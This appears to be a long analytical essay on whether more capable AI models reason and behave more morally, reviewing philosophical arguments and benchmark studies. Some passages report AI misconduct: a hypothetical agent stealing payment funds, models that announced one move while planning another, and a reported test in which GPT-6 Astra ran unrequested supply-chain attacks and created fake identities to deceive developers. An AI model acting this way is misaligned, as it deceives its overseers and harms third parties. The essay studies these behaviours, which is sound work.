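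They imagine a superintelligent Go player that works out that it could win by robbing a bank and bribing its opponent, or improve its chances by killing everyone. They ask why it wouldn't also work out that killing everyone is bad. Häggström replies that it could consider the idea and reject it. Intelligence makes some claims harder to believe, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. But if "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", killing everyone isn't bad as long as the number of wins stays the same. If "bad" means "breaks the Ten Commandments", the Go player can agree that killing is bad and still kill everyone.

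Häggström also claims that all intelligence is instrumental, but his argument doesn't need a claim that strong. The danger is real if a system could escape our control without sharing our values. Such a system would have to understand people very well, including what they think is right. But the three-year-olds in Section 6 who had lessons about other people's minds used what they learned to win treats by deception, and a machine could likewise use its knowledge of our moral beliefs to deceive us.

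Müller and Cannon are more persuasive when they ask where such a system would come from. A program that plays board games has no information about anything beyond the board, so someone has to explain how it would start reasoning about banks. AI models trained on large amounts of text have since made this less puzzling, because they learn about games, banks and off switches together.

### Suppose there are moral truths

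Another argument starts from metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and whether they can be true:

1. Some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them (moral realism).
2. A superintelligence would know these truths.
3. Anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is motivated to do it (moral internalism).
4. So a superintelligence would be motivated to do what is right.

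Häggström calls this combination of assumptions "the Moral Realism Tall Order" and doubts it, but each part has respectable support. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards realism, and about 41% did so for internalism. If the two views were unrelated, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the real figure is probably lower.

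Many internalists also hold only a weaker view, that a moral judgment motivates people who are psychologically normal or fully rational, or that it provides some motivation, which other motives can outweigh. A thief, for example, may feel some guilt about taking a wallet and still take it. A superintelligence might not be psychologically normal in the required sense, or it might have some moral motivation that is outweighed by another goal, such as making paperclips.

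Dung accepts the strong version of internalism but still rejects the conclusion. In his view, internalism is about what counts as a moral judgment, not how an agent will change as it gets cleverer. Similarly, a sincere apology requires being sorry, but you can't make a boy sorry by teaching him more about apologies. If a machine says that killing is wrong and then kills everyone, a strong internalist will conclude that it never sincerely judged killing to be wrong, which Dung calls "not comforting".

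A defender of the argument could reply that this machine lacks a kind of knowledge and that a true superintelligence wouldn't lack any, but this makes superintelligence moral by definition. A machine that matched it in everything except sincere moral judgment could overpower us just as easily, whatever we called it. Bostrom allows for such a machine. He says that even if moral facts motivate everyone who fully grasps them, an agent could be superb at achieving its goals and lack whatever ability it takes to grasp those facts. To rule this out, we would need evidence that an agent can't have the first ability without the second, and metaethics doesn't provide it.

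Even a superintelligence that obeyed the moral truth might not be safe for us. Häggström cites Bostrom's example in which the true morality is to maximise pleasure. Human brains produce pleasure inefficiently, so the machine would have a moral reason to replace them with something more efficient.

### Does every agent have to respect others' rights?

In *Reason and Morality* (1978), the American philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to derive morality from action itself. His argument doesn't assume that the agent cares about anyone else. Applied to a burglar called Leo, it goes roughly like this:

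1. Leo acts for a purpose, so he must think the purpose is good, at least good enough to act on.
2. He can't achieve any purpose without some freedom and well-being, so he must regard his own freedom and well-being as necessary goods.
3. So he must hold that other people ought not to take them away, which means claiming a right to them.
4. His ground for claiming this right is that he is an agent with purposes.
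5. Everyone else with purposes has the same ground, so Leo contradicts himself if he denies them the same right.

Kornai, Bukatin and Zombori (2023), in *Safety without alignment*, want to base AI safety on Gewirth's argument. They think alignment may fade as AI systems develop, whereas the systems' rationality can only increase, so an ethics tied to rationality would grow stronger with time. They point out that in 2019 David Fuenmayor and Christoph Benzmüller translated the argument into formal logic and verified it with a theorem prover, a program that checks proofs. This check is useful for finding gaps in the reasoning, but it shows only that the conclusion follows from the premises, not that the premises are true.

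The standard objection, which Alasdair MacIntyre and Bernard Williams both made in some form, is that needing freedom doesn't imply having a right to it. A chess player needs her queen, but she doesn't think her opponent wrongs her by taking it. Leo can likewise say that he wants people to leave him alone and will fight them if they don't, without claiming that they have a duty to leave him alone. If he claims no right, consistency doesn't require him to grant one to others. Gewirth's defenders answer that an agent who allows others to interfere is giving up something he must regard as necessary. But Leo resists interference, so he isn't allowing it, even though he doesn't call it wrong.

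Even if the argument works, Leo may notice the contradiction and still take the silver. Kornai and colleagues see this difficulty, which they illustrate with a person who knows she shouldn't eat another slice of cheesecake. They expect AI systems to combine a part that reasons logically with a part that pursues goals, and they don't claim to know which should control the other. They propose testing different designs in a closed environment where the system can only prove theorems. But if designers have to give the logical part control, the system's good behaviour depends on their design as well as on its intelligence.

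### From gifted children to superintelligence

Popular writers usually argue from what clever people are like instead. Alan Thompson, for example, advised the families of gifted children before he turned to AI, and he thinks such children are unusually compassionate and fair. In *Solace* (Thompson, 2025), he compares GPT-4's score of 55.68 on the Defining Issues Test with the scores of two gifted children, 50 and 48, and sees the same pattern in machines. He concludes that "greater intelligence brings greater good".

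The human evidence in this comparison is weaker than Thompson suggests. As Section 5 described, academic ability correlates modestly with moral reasoning, and a study of young children found almost no correlation between intelligence and moral motivation. Thompson's human examples are also alike in nearly everything except intelligence, so they don't show what effect intelligence would have in an agent without those shared traits.

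Dung mentions a similar argument from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who observes that very few great scientists supported the Nazis. But many of those who left Germany were Jewish and had lost their posts under an April 1933 law, so their departure is poor evidence that intelligence led them to reject Nazism. Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, who had both won the Nobel Prize in Physics, were committed Nazis.

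Thompson discusses one exception, Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", who had an IQ of 167 and killed three people with bombs. At nine months old, Kaczynski went into hospital with hives, spent a week in isolation and came home limp and unresponsive. Thompson suggests that this trauma damaged his ethics. He adds that AI models don't suffer as people do, so they are likely to stay kind.

A week in hospital is a weak explanation for murders committed decades later. If Thompson is right about it, the case also counts against his main claim, because it would mean that whether gifted children become good depends on the care they receive as babies, and that even an exceptional mind can go badly wrong without it. An AI model has never had that care, so its immunity to trauma is little reassurance.

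### What a childhood supplies

Human children get at least four things besides growing mental capacity that could help to make them moral:

- They become attached to the adults who look after them, so another person's distress matters to them before they can reason about it. The psychologist Grazyna Kochanska found that toddlers who had a warm, responsive relationship with their mothers were later more likely to follow rules when nobody was watching.
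- They depend on their peers. A boy who cheats at marbles soon has nobody to play with, and he can't order the others to stay.
- Adults punish them, which teaches them that some acts have a cost, often before they understand why the acts are wrong.
- They are vulnerable in the same ways as everyone around them. A girl who has been hit knows what hitting feels like, and a rule against it protects her too.

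Evolution probably contributes as well. Bostrom suggests that any intelligent social species might have loyalty, resentment of free-riders and concern for reputation, but that an artificial mind needn't have any of these traits.

Of these four, dependence on peers matters most in Piaget's explanation of moral development. It requires some shared vulnerability, because a player who would lose nothing if the game broke up wouldn't need to find out what the others wanted. Attachment matters less. Piaget thought that a young child's respect for her parents mixes affection with fear, which explains why she obeys them but not why she later judges their rules for herself. His explanation doesn't need punishment by adults, which he thought could hold children back.

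Alignment training is more like a parent's rules than a game of marbles among children, because the model can't negotiate which answers are rewarded or refuse to take part. If Piaget's account applied to AI, a model trained only this way would remain heteronomous, meaning it would follow rules because an authority set them, however well it argued. But Piaget studied children, and his interviews don't rule out that a system trained on millions of written arguments could become autonomous another way.

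Dependence on people may also stop encouraging moral behavior once a system becomes powerful enough. Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, consider three ways intelligence might lead to kindness: an AI might find kindness useful, keep a kind disposition it already had, or come to value human welfare for its own sake. They judge each insufficient or unlikely unless someone designs for it. Usefulness looks especially fragile, because an AI that no longer needed people would lose that reason to treat them well, whereas a child can't outgrow her need for others so completely.

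### What would Habermas ask of an AI system?

Habermas thought that a person who speaks in earnest claims at once that what she says is true, that it is right by norms the listener can accept, and that she means it. She can defend the first two claims with reasons, but she can't prove her sincerity by argument, so the listener has to see whether her later conduct fits her words.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla, the neighbours from Section 3, had asked an AI model when Ben should play the piano. The model could have suggested the hours they eventually chose and given reasons for them. They could then have judged the proposal by those reasons, as they would an argument in a book, without asking whether the model was sincere.

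Sincerity and accountability matter once the model makes a commitment of its own. Suppose it monitors the noise in the building and promises Ben that it won't send recordings to the landlord. To hold it to that promise, Ben needs the same system to be there next week, with a record of what it said, and able to change its behavior if he shows that it broke its word. He can't do this with a model that starts each conversation with no memory of the last one, though he could hold the company that runs it responsible.

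Designers can give an AI system a memory, and it might eventually offer more than people can. Bostrom describes an agent that makes keeping its commitments one of its final goals and lets others inspect the change, so that they will trust it enough to make a deal. Habermas would call that motive strategic, because the agent is trying to get what it wants rather than to reach an understanding. But children often start sharing for strategic reasons too, and some come to care about fairness.

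The paperclip maker could attend the neighbours' meeting and argue brilliantly. It would change its position if someone threatened it or offered it more paperclips, but it would never treat Ana's need for sleep as a reason to do so. It could therefore bargain with the neighbours, but it couldn't take part in what Habermas calls discourse.

We can test whether a real AI model is sincere, without deciding whether it has feelings, by checking whether it does what it says it will, especially when it has an incentive not to. The models in Section 1 that announced one move while privately planning another failed this test. A pass would be harder to interpret, because developers can train a model to be consistent in the situations they test, and it may behave differently in others.

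### Why people expect clever machines to be good

Many people seem to assume that a more intelligent machine would be more moral. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett (2026) report nine studies of this assumption, all with preregistered hypotheses or analyses. They give a total of 3,895 participants, though the nine samples they list add up to 3,913. The participants, mainly British, read descriptions of an AI or a person and rated that agent's character.

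In one study, participants read about an agent whose intelligence rose from very low to superhuman. The agent was either a man called Tom, who had taken a pill, or an AI called OmegaAI, which had benefited from a breakthrough in machine learning. On a seven-point scale, participants' ratings of Tom's morality rose by about 0.2 points and their ratings of OmegaAI's rose by about 1.1.

These participants might have meant only that OmegaAI would understand morality better. In three of the studies, with 1,080 participants, Myers and Everett therefore asked separately about moral competence (knowing moral norms, predicting good and bad outcomes, and explaining judgments) and moral motivation (wanting to avoid harm, help others and be fair). They also told participants that "intelligence" meant only the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever those goals are. The table shows how ratings changed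 in the study that measured them before and after the increase in intelligence.

| Rating, on a seven-point scale | Change for Tom | Change for OmegaAI |
|---|---|---|
| Moral competence | +2.4 | +2.5 |
| Moral motivation | +0.8 | +1.8 |
| Trustworthiness | +0.2 (could be chance) | +2.0 |
| Danger | +0.5 | −0.4 |

When people in another study were asked directly what the increase in intelligence would cause, they again expected both competence and motivation to rise, and competence to rise more. Those who expected a larger gain in motivation also expected a larger gain in trustworthiness. The results for danger were inconsistent. In this study, people thought greater intelligence would make OmegaAI more dangerous but also more trustworthy.

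Myers and Everett conclude that people resist the orthogonality thesis. The three studies that measured motivation separately don't quite establish this, because they compared very low intelligence with very high intelligence. An agent that understands almost nothing can't do much to be fair or avoid harm, so participants may have thought, as Kohlberg did, that morality requires a minimum of intelligence. Such a minimum doesn't easily explain the results of two of the other studies, in which the AI started out about as capable as current models and participants still rated it as more moral after its intelligence rose. But those two studies measured morality as a whole, so participants may have expected the AI to understand morality better without caring about it more. A better test would measure expected motivation when an already capable AI becomes brilliant. Myers and Everett suggest varying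 intelligence and morality together, to find out whether people see intelligence as necessary but not sufficient for morality.

People who infer that a more intelligent agent is more moral may be right about many of today's AI models. Myers and Everett accept that more capable models now tend to agree more closely with human moral intuitions, but they attribute this largely to safety training. If they are right, someone who trusts a model because it is intelligent will be badly misled when a developer releases an equally intelligent one without that training.

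## Do more capable AI models reason better about moral questions?

Researchers first tested this with the Defining Issues Test (DIT), which psychologists had been giving to people since the 1970s. In *Probing the Moral Development of Large Language Models through Defining Issues Test*, Tanmay, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) gave it to seven AI models, using five of the original dilemmas and four new ones. As with people, models earned points by ranking principled considerations highly. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, averaged 29.84, slightly below the 30.56 expected from random ranking. GPT-4, released in 2023, averaged 55.68, which is within the typical range for graduate students (53 to 63) and above that for college students and other adults (40 to 46).

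Senior high school students score about 30, and so does random ranking. GPT-3 couldn't follow the full instructions, and when the researchers simplified them, it often chose the considerations in positions 1, 3, 5 and 7 regardless of their content, so it wasn't reasoning like a teenager.

The table shows how the models did on the eight dilemmas that all of them answered. The sizes are those the researchers give.

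| Model | Parameters | Average DIT score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 31.20 |
| GPT-3.5 | 175 billion | 49.48 |
| ChatGPT, July 2023 | 175 billion | 51.55 |
| PaLM-2 | Undisclosed | 52.24 |
| Llama2-Chat | 70 billion | 52.85 |
| ChatGPT, December 2022 | 175 billion | 56.44 |
| GPT-4 | Undisclosed | 58.81 |

Size can't explain the 18-point gap between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, because both have 175 billion parameters. Llama2-Chat has fewer than half as many and still beat GPT-3.5. Tanmay and colleagues think alignment training made the later OpenAI models better at following instructions. If so, part of their lead over GPT-3 comes from being able to follow the test's instructions.

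The scores also varied widely between dilemmas. No model beat chance on two of the nine, which are about whether to report an escaped prisoner who has since lived an exemplary life and whether to hire a minority applicant in a prejudiced community. GPT-4 did worse than most of the other models on one of the new dilemmas, in which a teacher named Rajesh can rent a home near his school only if he hides from his vegetarian neighbours that he eats meat. People's scores vary between dilemmas too, so we would need human scores for each one to know how unusual the models' variation is.

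A later study in several languages, *Do Moral Judgment and Reasoning Capability of LLMs Change with Language?* (2024), found that GPT-4 scored above 40 in all of them and lowest in Hindi. In the hiring dilemma, every model reached the same verdict but gave most weight to personal interest.

Han (2023), in *Potential Benefits of Employing Large Language Models in Research in Moral Education*, gave ChatGPT a shorter version of the test, with 24 questions and three answer options each. ChatGPT chose the principled answer 11 times, for a score of 45.83, which placed it at the 40th percentile of 1,596 undergraduates. Someone guessing at random would score at least as high about one time in seven.

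Han then asked ChatGPT to draw moral lessons from Martin Luther King's *Letter from Birmingham Jail* and apply them to the escaped prisoner. ChatGPT had earlier said that the neighbour should report him, but now it said that she shouldn't, and gave principled reasons. Han suggests that this may be moral learning, but a model that was only following instructions would probably have done the same. A better test would also include a letter in praise of strict obedience, to see whether ChatGPT would criticise it.

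Better general reasoning does not seem to guarantee a higher DIT score. DeepSeek-R1, released in 2025, learned to reason at length before answering and is much better than the original GPT-4 at mathematics. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that it scored 35 on the DIT in English and 29 in Chinese, compared with 55.68 and 49.44 for GPT-4. The gap is large, though differences in how the two teams set up the test may account for some of it.

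### Stage 5 and above

The results are very different when models write their own answers. Kasat and colleagues (Section 1) gave 13 models the Heinz dilemma, the trolley problem, and dilemmas about an overcrowded lifeboat, a doctor deciding whether to tell the truth, stolen food and a broken promise. They asked each question in three ways: directly, with an instruction to reason step by step, and with an instruction to answer as a moral philosopher.

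AI judges placed 86% of the answers at Stages 5 and 6 and only 10% at Stage 4, where the paper puts about half of human adults. The models' averages ranged from 5.00 for Qwen3-32B to 6.00 for a version of Qwen3-235B that reasons before it answers. The wording of the request made little difference. Answers averaged 5.20 when the models were asked directly and 5.61 when they were given the role of a philosopher, a gap that could be due to chance.

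DeepSeek-R1 averaged 5.33 in this study, although it had scored close to chance on the DIT. We would expect the opposite in people, because recognising a good reason is usually easier than producing one. Perhaps the model easily writes arguments that scorers count as principled, but doesn't rank such considerations as most important when it has to choose among 12. The two studies used different dilemmas and scoring, so this explanation needs a direct test.

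Kasat and colleagues call the models' performance "moral ventriloquism". They argue that alignment training has taught models the language of mature moral reasoning without the development that normally comes before it. They acknowledge that their evidence can't prove this, and that their method may be partly circular, since alignment training encourages the kind of answer that Kohlberg's highest stages describe.

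As a partial check, they point to Qwen3-30B Coder, a model specialised for programming, which they say had less moral training and scored lower than general models. But their table gives it 5.33, above the 5.00 of Qwen3-32B, a general model of nearly the same size from the same company.

The use of AI judges is another weakness. Three AI models rated the answers, and their average ratings were close, between 5.35 and 5.47, but judges with similar averages can still rate individual answers differently. The judges had also been through alignment training themselves, so all three may overrate lofty language. No human scorers checked their ratings.

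The comparison with humans is also weak. Kasat and colleagues base it partly on the Moral Machine experiment, in which millions of people chose whom a self-driving car should spare but weren't sorted into Kohlberg's stages.

The paper treats the models' consistency across dilemmas as a further sign that they weren't really reasoning. Their average stage differed by only 0.33 between the highest-scoring dilemma and the lowest. But Kohlberg would have expected similar consistency from a person who had reached Stage 5, because he thought people reason at much the same stage whatever the problem. The models' choices also changed from case to case, so they must have been responding to something in the stories. Nearly all of them recommended breaking the rule in the trolley, stolen food and promise dilemmas, and nearly all recommended following it in the doctor's case.

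Some of the paper's figures also contradict one another. In the main results, Stage 4 makes up 10% of all answers, but according to one chart's caption, only two models gave any Stage 4 answers, about 11% of the time, which would be less than 2% overall. The stage percentages imply an average of 5.12, but averaging the 13 models' scores gives 5.38. The text describes every model as highly consistent across dilemmas, but another caption calls DeepSeek-V3.1's consistency notably low. These errors don't undermine the finding that most answers sounded postconventional, but they are a good reason not to rely on small differences between models.

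### Does size predict moral stage?

Kasat and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.52 between a model's size and its average stage, and call it statistically significant. A rank correlation measures how closely two orderings agree, from −1 for exact opposites to 1 for a perfect match. With 13 models, the correlation has to be about 0.56 or higher to be significant on the usual two-sided test, so 0.52 falls just short.

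We can repeat the calculation for the seven models whose sizes appear in the paper's table of averages. We rank the models by size and by stage, then square the difference between each model's two ranks.

| Model | Parameters | Mean stage | Rank by size | Rank by stage | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B (Thinking) | 235 billion | 6.00 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120 billion | 5.28 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
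| Qwen3-80B | 80 billion | 5.67 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70 billion | 5.22 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 billion | 5.00 | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B Coder | 30 billion | 5.33 | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Ministral 8B | 8 billion | 5.17 | 7 | 6 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 20. For *n* models, the rank correlation is 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) ÷ (*n*³ − *n*), here 1 − 120 ÷ 336, or about 0.64. With only seven models, the correlation would have to reach about 0.79 to be significant. The larger models tend to score higher, but a pattern this strong could easily be chance.

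A second analysis in the paper sorts the models into small, medium and large, and finds a significant effect of size (*p* = 0.003), which accounts for 5% of the variation in stage. This result is less certain than it looks, because the analysis treats its 234 observations as independent when they come from only 13 models, each tested on six dilemmas in three ways. Eighteen answers from Ministral 8B, for example, are good evidence about that model but don't amount to evidence about 18 small models.

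Even a perfect analysis of these scores would reveal little about which models reason better, because every model is already near the top of the scale. Similarly, a maths test so easy that the whole class gets at least 83% is a poor measure of who is better at maths. The study therefore leaves open whether moral reasoning still improves with capability, but it does show that Kohlberg's stages, scored this way, are no longer useful for measuring any improvement.

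### When the reasons don't match the choice

Kasat and colleagues use the term "moral decoupling" for a mismatch between a model's moral argument and its choice. For example, a model might argue that a life is worth more than any property right, then say that Heinz shouldn't steal the drug because stealing is illegal. Its argument belongs to Stage 5 or 6, but its choice seems to come from Stage 4. The mismatches were largest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and smallest in DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B (Thinking), two models trained to reason at length. Across all models, reasons and choices were fairly strongly related (0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1).

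The models trained for reasoning contradicted themselves least, which seems to be the paper's best evidence that capability matters. But one of its charts labels breaking the rule as the "principled" choice, although Kohlberg scored reasons rather than verdicts. A model might say that the doctor should tell a patient the truth because patients have a right to make decisions about their own lives. That is a principled reason for following a rule, so it would be wrong to count it as a mismatch.

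To measure incoherence properly, a scorer could read the model's argument with its choice hidden and predict that choice. A wrong prediction would suggest that the argument doesn't support the choice, whichever option the model chose.

All of this concerns what a model recommends on paper. Whether it would act on its own recommendation is a separate matter.

### Are ethics tests really capability tests?

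Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) worried in *Safetywashing* that AI companies could present ordinary gains in capability as progress in safety. To find out which safety benchmarks make this possible, they needed a single measure of each model's general capability.

Researchers collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks that cover subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put the scores on a common scale, with the average model at 0 on each benchmark, and then used principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most. A model that does well on nearly everything gets a high score on this combination, which is similar to the general intelligence factor that psychologists extract from batteries of tests. The combination captured 71% of the variation in the models' scores. Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85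 on it, Llama-2 7B scored −1.86 and a tiny Qwen model scored −7.56.

Next they ranked the models by capability and by their scores on each safety benchmark, and correlated the two rankings.

| Benchmark | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising ordinary moral norms in everyday situations | .82 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text adventure games | −.50 |
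| Sycophancy | Not repeating back the answer the user prefers | −.67 |

The correlation of .82 is as high as that between the maths sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college admission tests. A model's general capability alone predicts its rank on ETHICS quite well. On the other two benchmarks, more capable models tended to do worse.

Ren and colleagues suggest that ETHICS measures moral knowledge, while the other two measure how a model tends to behave. That would fit the human research, where cognitive ability was more closely linked to judging well than to being motivated to act well. They report that their results generally changed little with base models, so the link between capability and moral knowledge probably doesn't depend on alignment training. A model that learns more from text will also learn more of what people have written about right and wrong.

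The models in this study varied enormously in ability, though, which makes the correlation larger. Some could barely follow a paragraph, and such models will fail an ethics test for the same reason they fail a history test. A correlation of .82 across such a group doesn't mean the more capable of two strong models will also be better at ethics.

### Grading the reasoning

ETHICS has an answer key, which limits it to cases where most people agree. *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) covers harder cases by grading the model's reasoning instead of its answer. It contains 1,000 dilemmas, from whether to eat a friend's unappealing meal to whether an AI agent should bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children. For these dilemmas, 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for what a good analysis should include or avoid. Each criterion has a weight from −3 to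 +3, and an AI judge decides whether the model's reasoning meets it.

On average, the 14 models met 81% of the criteria for avoiding illegal or harmful advice, but only 48% of those for weighing conflicting considerations. (The 48% is from the paper's table; its text says 41.5%.) In one case, coaches worried that an AI chess tutor might weaken students' ability to think for themselves. Gemini 2.5 Pro's response didn't connect this to the risk of worse results in the students' upcoming tournaments, but the smaller GPT-5-mini's did.

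Scores on *MoReBench* had almost no relation to scores in mathematics, programming or general knowledge, with correlations from −.25 to .22. This is compatible with Ren and colleagues' results, despite the apparent conflict, because all 14 models were fairly strong. Differences in ability predict less within a select group, such as students who have all been admitted to college. The sample was also so small that an observed correlation of .22 is consistent with a true one anywhere from about −.35 to .67.

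Chiu's team also report that larger models didn't reason better than smaller ones from the same family. In the Claude, GPT-oss and Qwen3 families, the smallest model scored highest. But smaller models tend to write out more of their reasoning, which gives them more chances to meet a criterion. When the researchers adjusted for length, the largest model scored highest in four of the five families. Whether larger models reason better therefore depends on whether a long answer should get credit for everything it mentions, which may depend on how much time the reader has.

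The AI judge was reasonably accurate but not excellent. The researchers compared its decisions with human experts' on 7,176 pairs of answers and criteria. Its agreement with the experts, measured by a statistic called F1, was at least 76 out of 100 for every group of answers they checked. The judge is accurate enough to find large differences between models, but its errors could distort small ones.

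### How low is a low score?

The philosophers Zhu and Lazar (2026) disputed the pessimistic interpretation of these results in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* They pointed out that the experts had listed criteria while the models had written essays, and nobody covers every relevant point in an essay. They therefore gave models the experts' task. On 100 of the cases, lists by Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro included 84% to 89% of the human considerations by weight. The same models' essays had scored 68% to 72%.

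Four small, older models did nearly as well at writing lists (81% to 86%), but their essays scored only 54% to 58%. Mistral 7B, a model from 2023, covered more of the experts' considerations than Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the method is sound, models of very different ability can name what matters in a dilemma, but the stronger ones are better at using it in an argument. However, a list of general points, such as "considers everyone affected", will match something in almost any philosopher's list, so the small models' success may show only that such lists are easy to write.

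Zhu and Lazar also thought many of the experts' criteria were too specific. The experts' instructions said that a criterion should describe what most good answers would include. GPT-5.4 checked all 11,450 criteria for the 500 public dilemmas against this rule and proposed changes, which Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed. The two models rewrote 44% of the criteria. Under the revised criteria, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3, and even Gemma 3 4B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, scored 89.0.

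They conclude that models reason about morality much better than people had thought. Their criticism of the original criteria is fair, but more general criteria are also easier to meet. When a small model and a frontier model both score about 89, either both reason well or the test has become too easy to tell them apart. The two models that revised the criteria were also among the 13 tested. GPT-5.4 gained 19.6 points and Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 17.3, compared with an average gain of 18.4.

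A better standard would be how well people do at the same task. Zhu and Lazar say that without such a comparison we can't tell whether a score of 60 is above or below human level. Chiu and colleagues collected something close to this when they checked their criteria. They had expert philosophers write careful analyses of 30 cases, arguing for opposite conclusions, and the two sides averaged 0.53 and 0.55 out of a possible 1. The analyses were only about 500 words each, and longer ones might have scored higher. Still, it is hard to call a model's reasoning poor for falling short of a standard that the philosophers didn't come close to either.

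Size matters little among recent models. On the original criteria, Qwen 3.5 9B scored 72.4, slightly more than GPT-5.4 at 70.2 and about the same as Claude Opus 4.6 at 73.0. It also scored far above older models with roughly the same number of parameters, so that difference must come from how developers trained the models.

### Reasoning, memory or style?

A model that gives an excellent answer to the Heinz dilemma may have reasoned its way there, been trained on hundreds of answers to it, or learned that raters like a certain kind of answer to any moral question. These explanations predict different results, so researchers can test them.

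If models mainly remember particular dilemmas, they should do worse on new ones. Chiu's team kept half of their dilemmas private to avoid this problem, which is called contamination. All six dilemmas in Kasat's study are classics or close relatives of them. The models' answers received the highest average stages on the two most famous, Heinz and the trolley problem, though only by a small margin. On the DIT, however, the two dilemmas that every model failed come from the original test, while most models did well on one of the four new dilemmas by Tanmay's team. Memory may help with some dilemmas, but it can't easily explain that pattern.

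Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *EMNLP*, offer stronger evidence against memory as the explanation. They wrote 88 new dilemmas about teaching, such as whether to keep a student's secret when school rules require the teacher to report it. Fourteen models answered as teachers, and nine human experts, rather than AI judges, voted on whether each answer was preconventional, conventional or postconventional. Models with stronger reasoning ability tended to reach higher levels. This is the clearest sign in the Kohlberg-style research that capability and moral reasoning rise together. But human experts can also mistake polished language for thought, so the study doesn't rule out the third explanation.

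Style is the hardest of the three to separate from reasoning, because a model can apply a learned style to a dilemma it has never seen. *Evaluating Developmental Cognition Capabilities of LLMs* (2026) shows how much a rating can depend on style. It placed models on a scale of adult development, which runs from depending on other people's expectations to living by one's own values. GPT-5.5 rated highest, at a transition between Stages 4 and 5, while GPT-5 Mini and GPT-4.1 Mini were between Stages 3 and 4, which matches the order of their general capability. But the explanation for GPT-5.5's rating includes praise for its "fluid, evolutionary understanding" of its "own unfolding identity". A person who talks that way may be describing years of change, but a language model can produce the same sentences without having changed, so the rating here seems to reward how the model describes itself.

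A model that has learned only a style should also be easy to distract, since it isn't tracking what matters in the case. Zhu and Lazar cite research by Shaw and colleagues in which irrelevant emotional details shifted models' moral judgments by more than 30%, even in cases that were not very ambiguous. People are distractible too, so this doesn't prove that models aren't reasoning, but it means that a good analysis of one version of a story is weak evidence that the model will analyse another version well.

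Students learn arguments from other people too, so a model that does this isn't necessarily faking its reasoning. But a student who understands an argument can also tell when it doesn't apply. Kasat and colleagues propose testing models for this ability with pairs of dilemmas in which the most impressive-sounding argument supports the wrong choice. For example, suppose the druggist offers Heinz the medicine for free, and Heinz would still rather break in at night. A model that understands why life comes before property will tell him to accept the offer, while one that has only learned how discussions of Heinz usually go may defend the burglary.

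Researchers can also look inside the model. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) examines and alters hidden states, the numerical values that a model computes as it produces each word, to see what changes. If altering the values that represent a moral principle changed a model's written argument but never its verdict, the model probably would not be using the principle to reach that verdict. If the verdict also changed, but only in cases where the principle is relevant, it would be much harder to argue that the model was only repeating a style.

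## Do more capable AI models behave better?

The mismatches between reasons and choices in the last section all appeared in answers to hypothetical questions. Tests of conduct give an AI model a task and a chance to do something it shouldn't. The results are easy to misread because a harmful act requires both willingness and ability, so a more capable model can do more harm than a less capable one without being more willing to.

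An AI agent is a model that carries out a task step by step, using tools such as a web browser. Suppose a company lets two agents handle its payments. It leaves open a way for them to take money from an account they aren't supposed to use, and runs each agent 1,000 times.

| | Runs in which it tries to take money | Share of tries that succeed | Runs in which it gets the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older agent | 400 | 10% | 40 |
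| Newer agent | 200 | 80% | 160 |

The newer agent tries to get the money half as often as the older one, but gets it four times as often. The company has good reason to fear the newer agent more, but would be wrong to conclude that the agent's moral motivation is worse.

Counting attempts is better than counting thefts, but attempts also depend on ability. An agent that doesn't notice an opportunity to steal can't try to, much as the three-year-olds in Section 6 didn't deceive anyone until they knew how. A weak agent may also do harm by accident, such as by paying the wrong supplier, and a more capable one will make fewer such mistakes whatever its motivation.

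### Attacks nobody asked for

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a comparison of this kind in September 2026. It tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra against two older OpenAI models in simulated cybersecurity exercises. The exercises were very hard, earlier attempts had failed, and internet access seemed to be on by mistake. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people will install) in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, though Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* notes that GPT-5.5 had a smaller set of tests. Nobody had asked for these attacks, and the targets were outside the exercise. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such behaviour.

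Ability alone could account for the gap between Astra and Sol. If Astra succeeded every time it tried, it tried in 29.2% of runs. Sol could have tried just as often and succeeded in about 22% of its attempts (6.3 ÷ 29.2). Astra is certainly the better hacker. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a later test in which both models tried to break into a well-defended simulated company network. Astra succeeded in every completed run and Sol in none.

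Astra probably tried more often as well. AISI found that it also did more of the things that lead up to an attack, such as creating fake identities to deceive developers and using fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. Creating a fake identity takes little technical skill, so Sol could presumably have done it too. Other AI models simulated the outside world, and an attack succeeded if the simulator wrote that it had. Technical skill may therefore have mattered less than it would against a real target.

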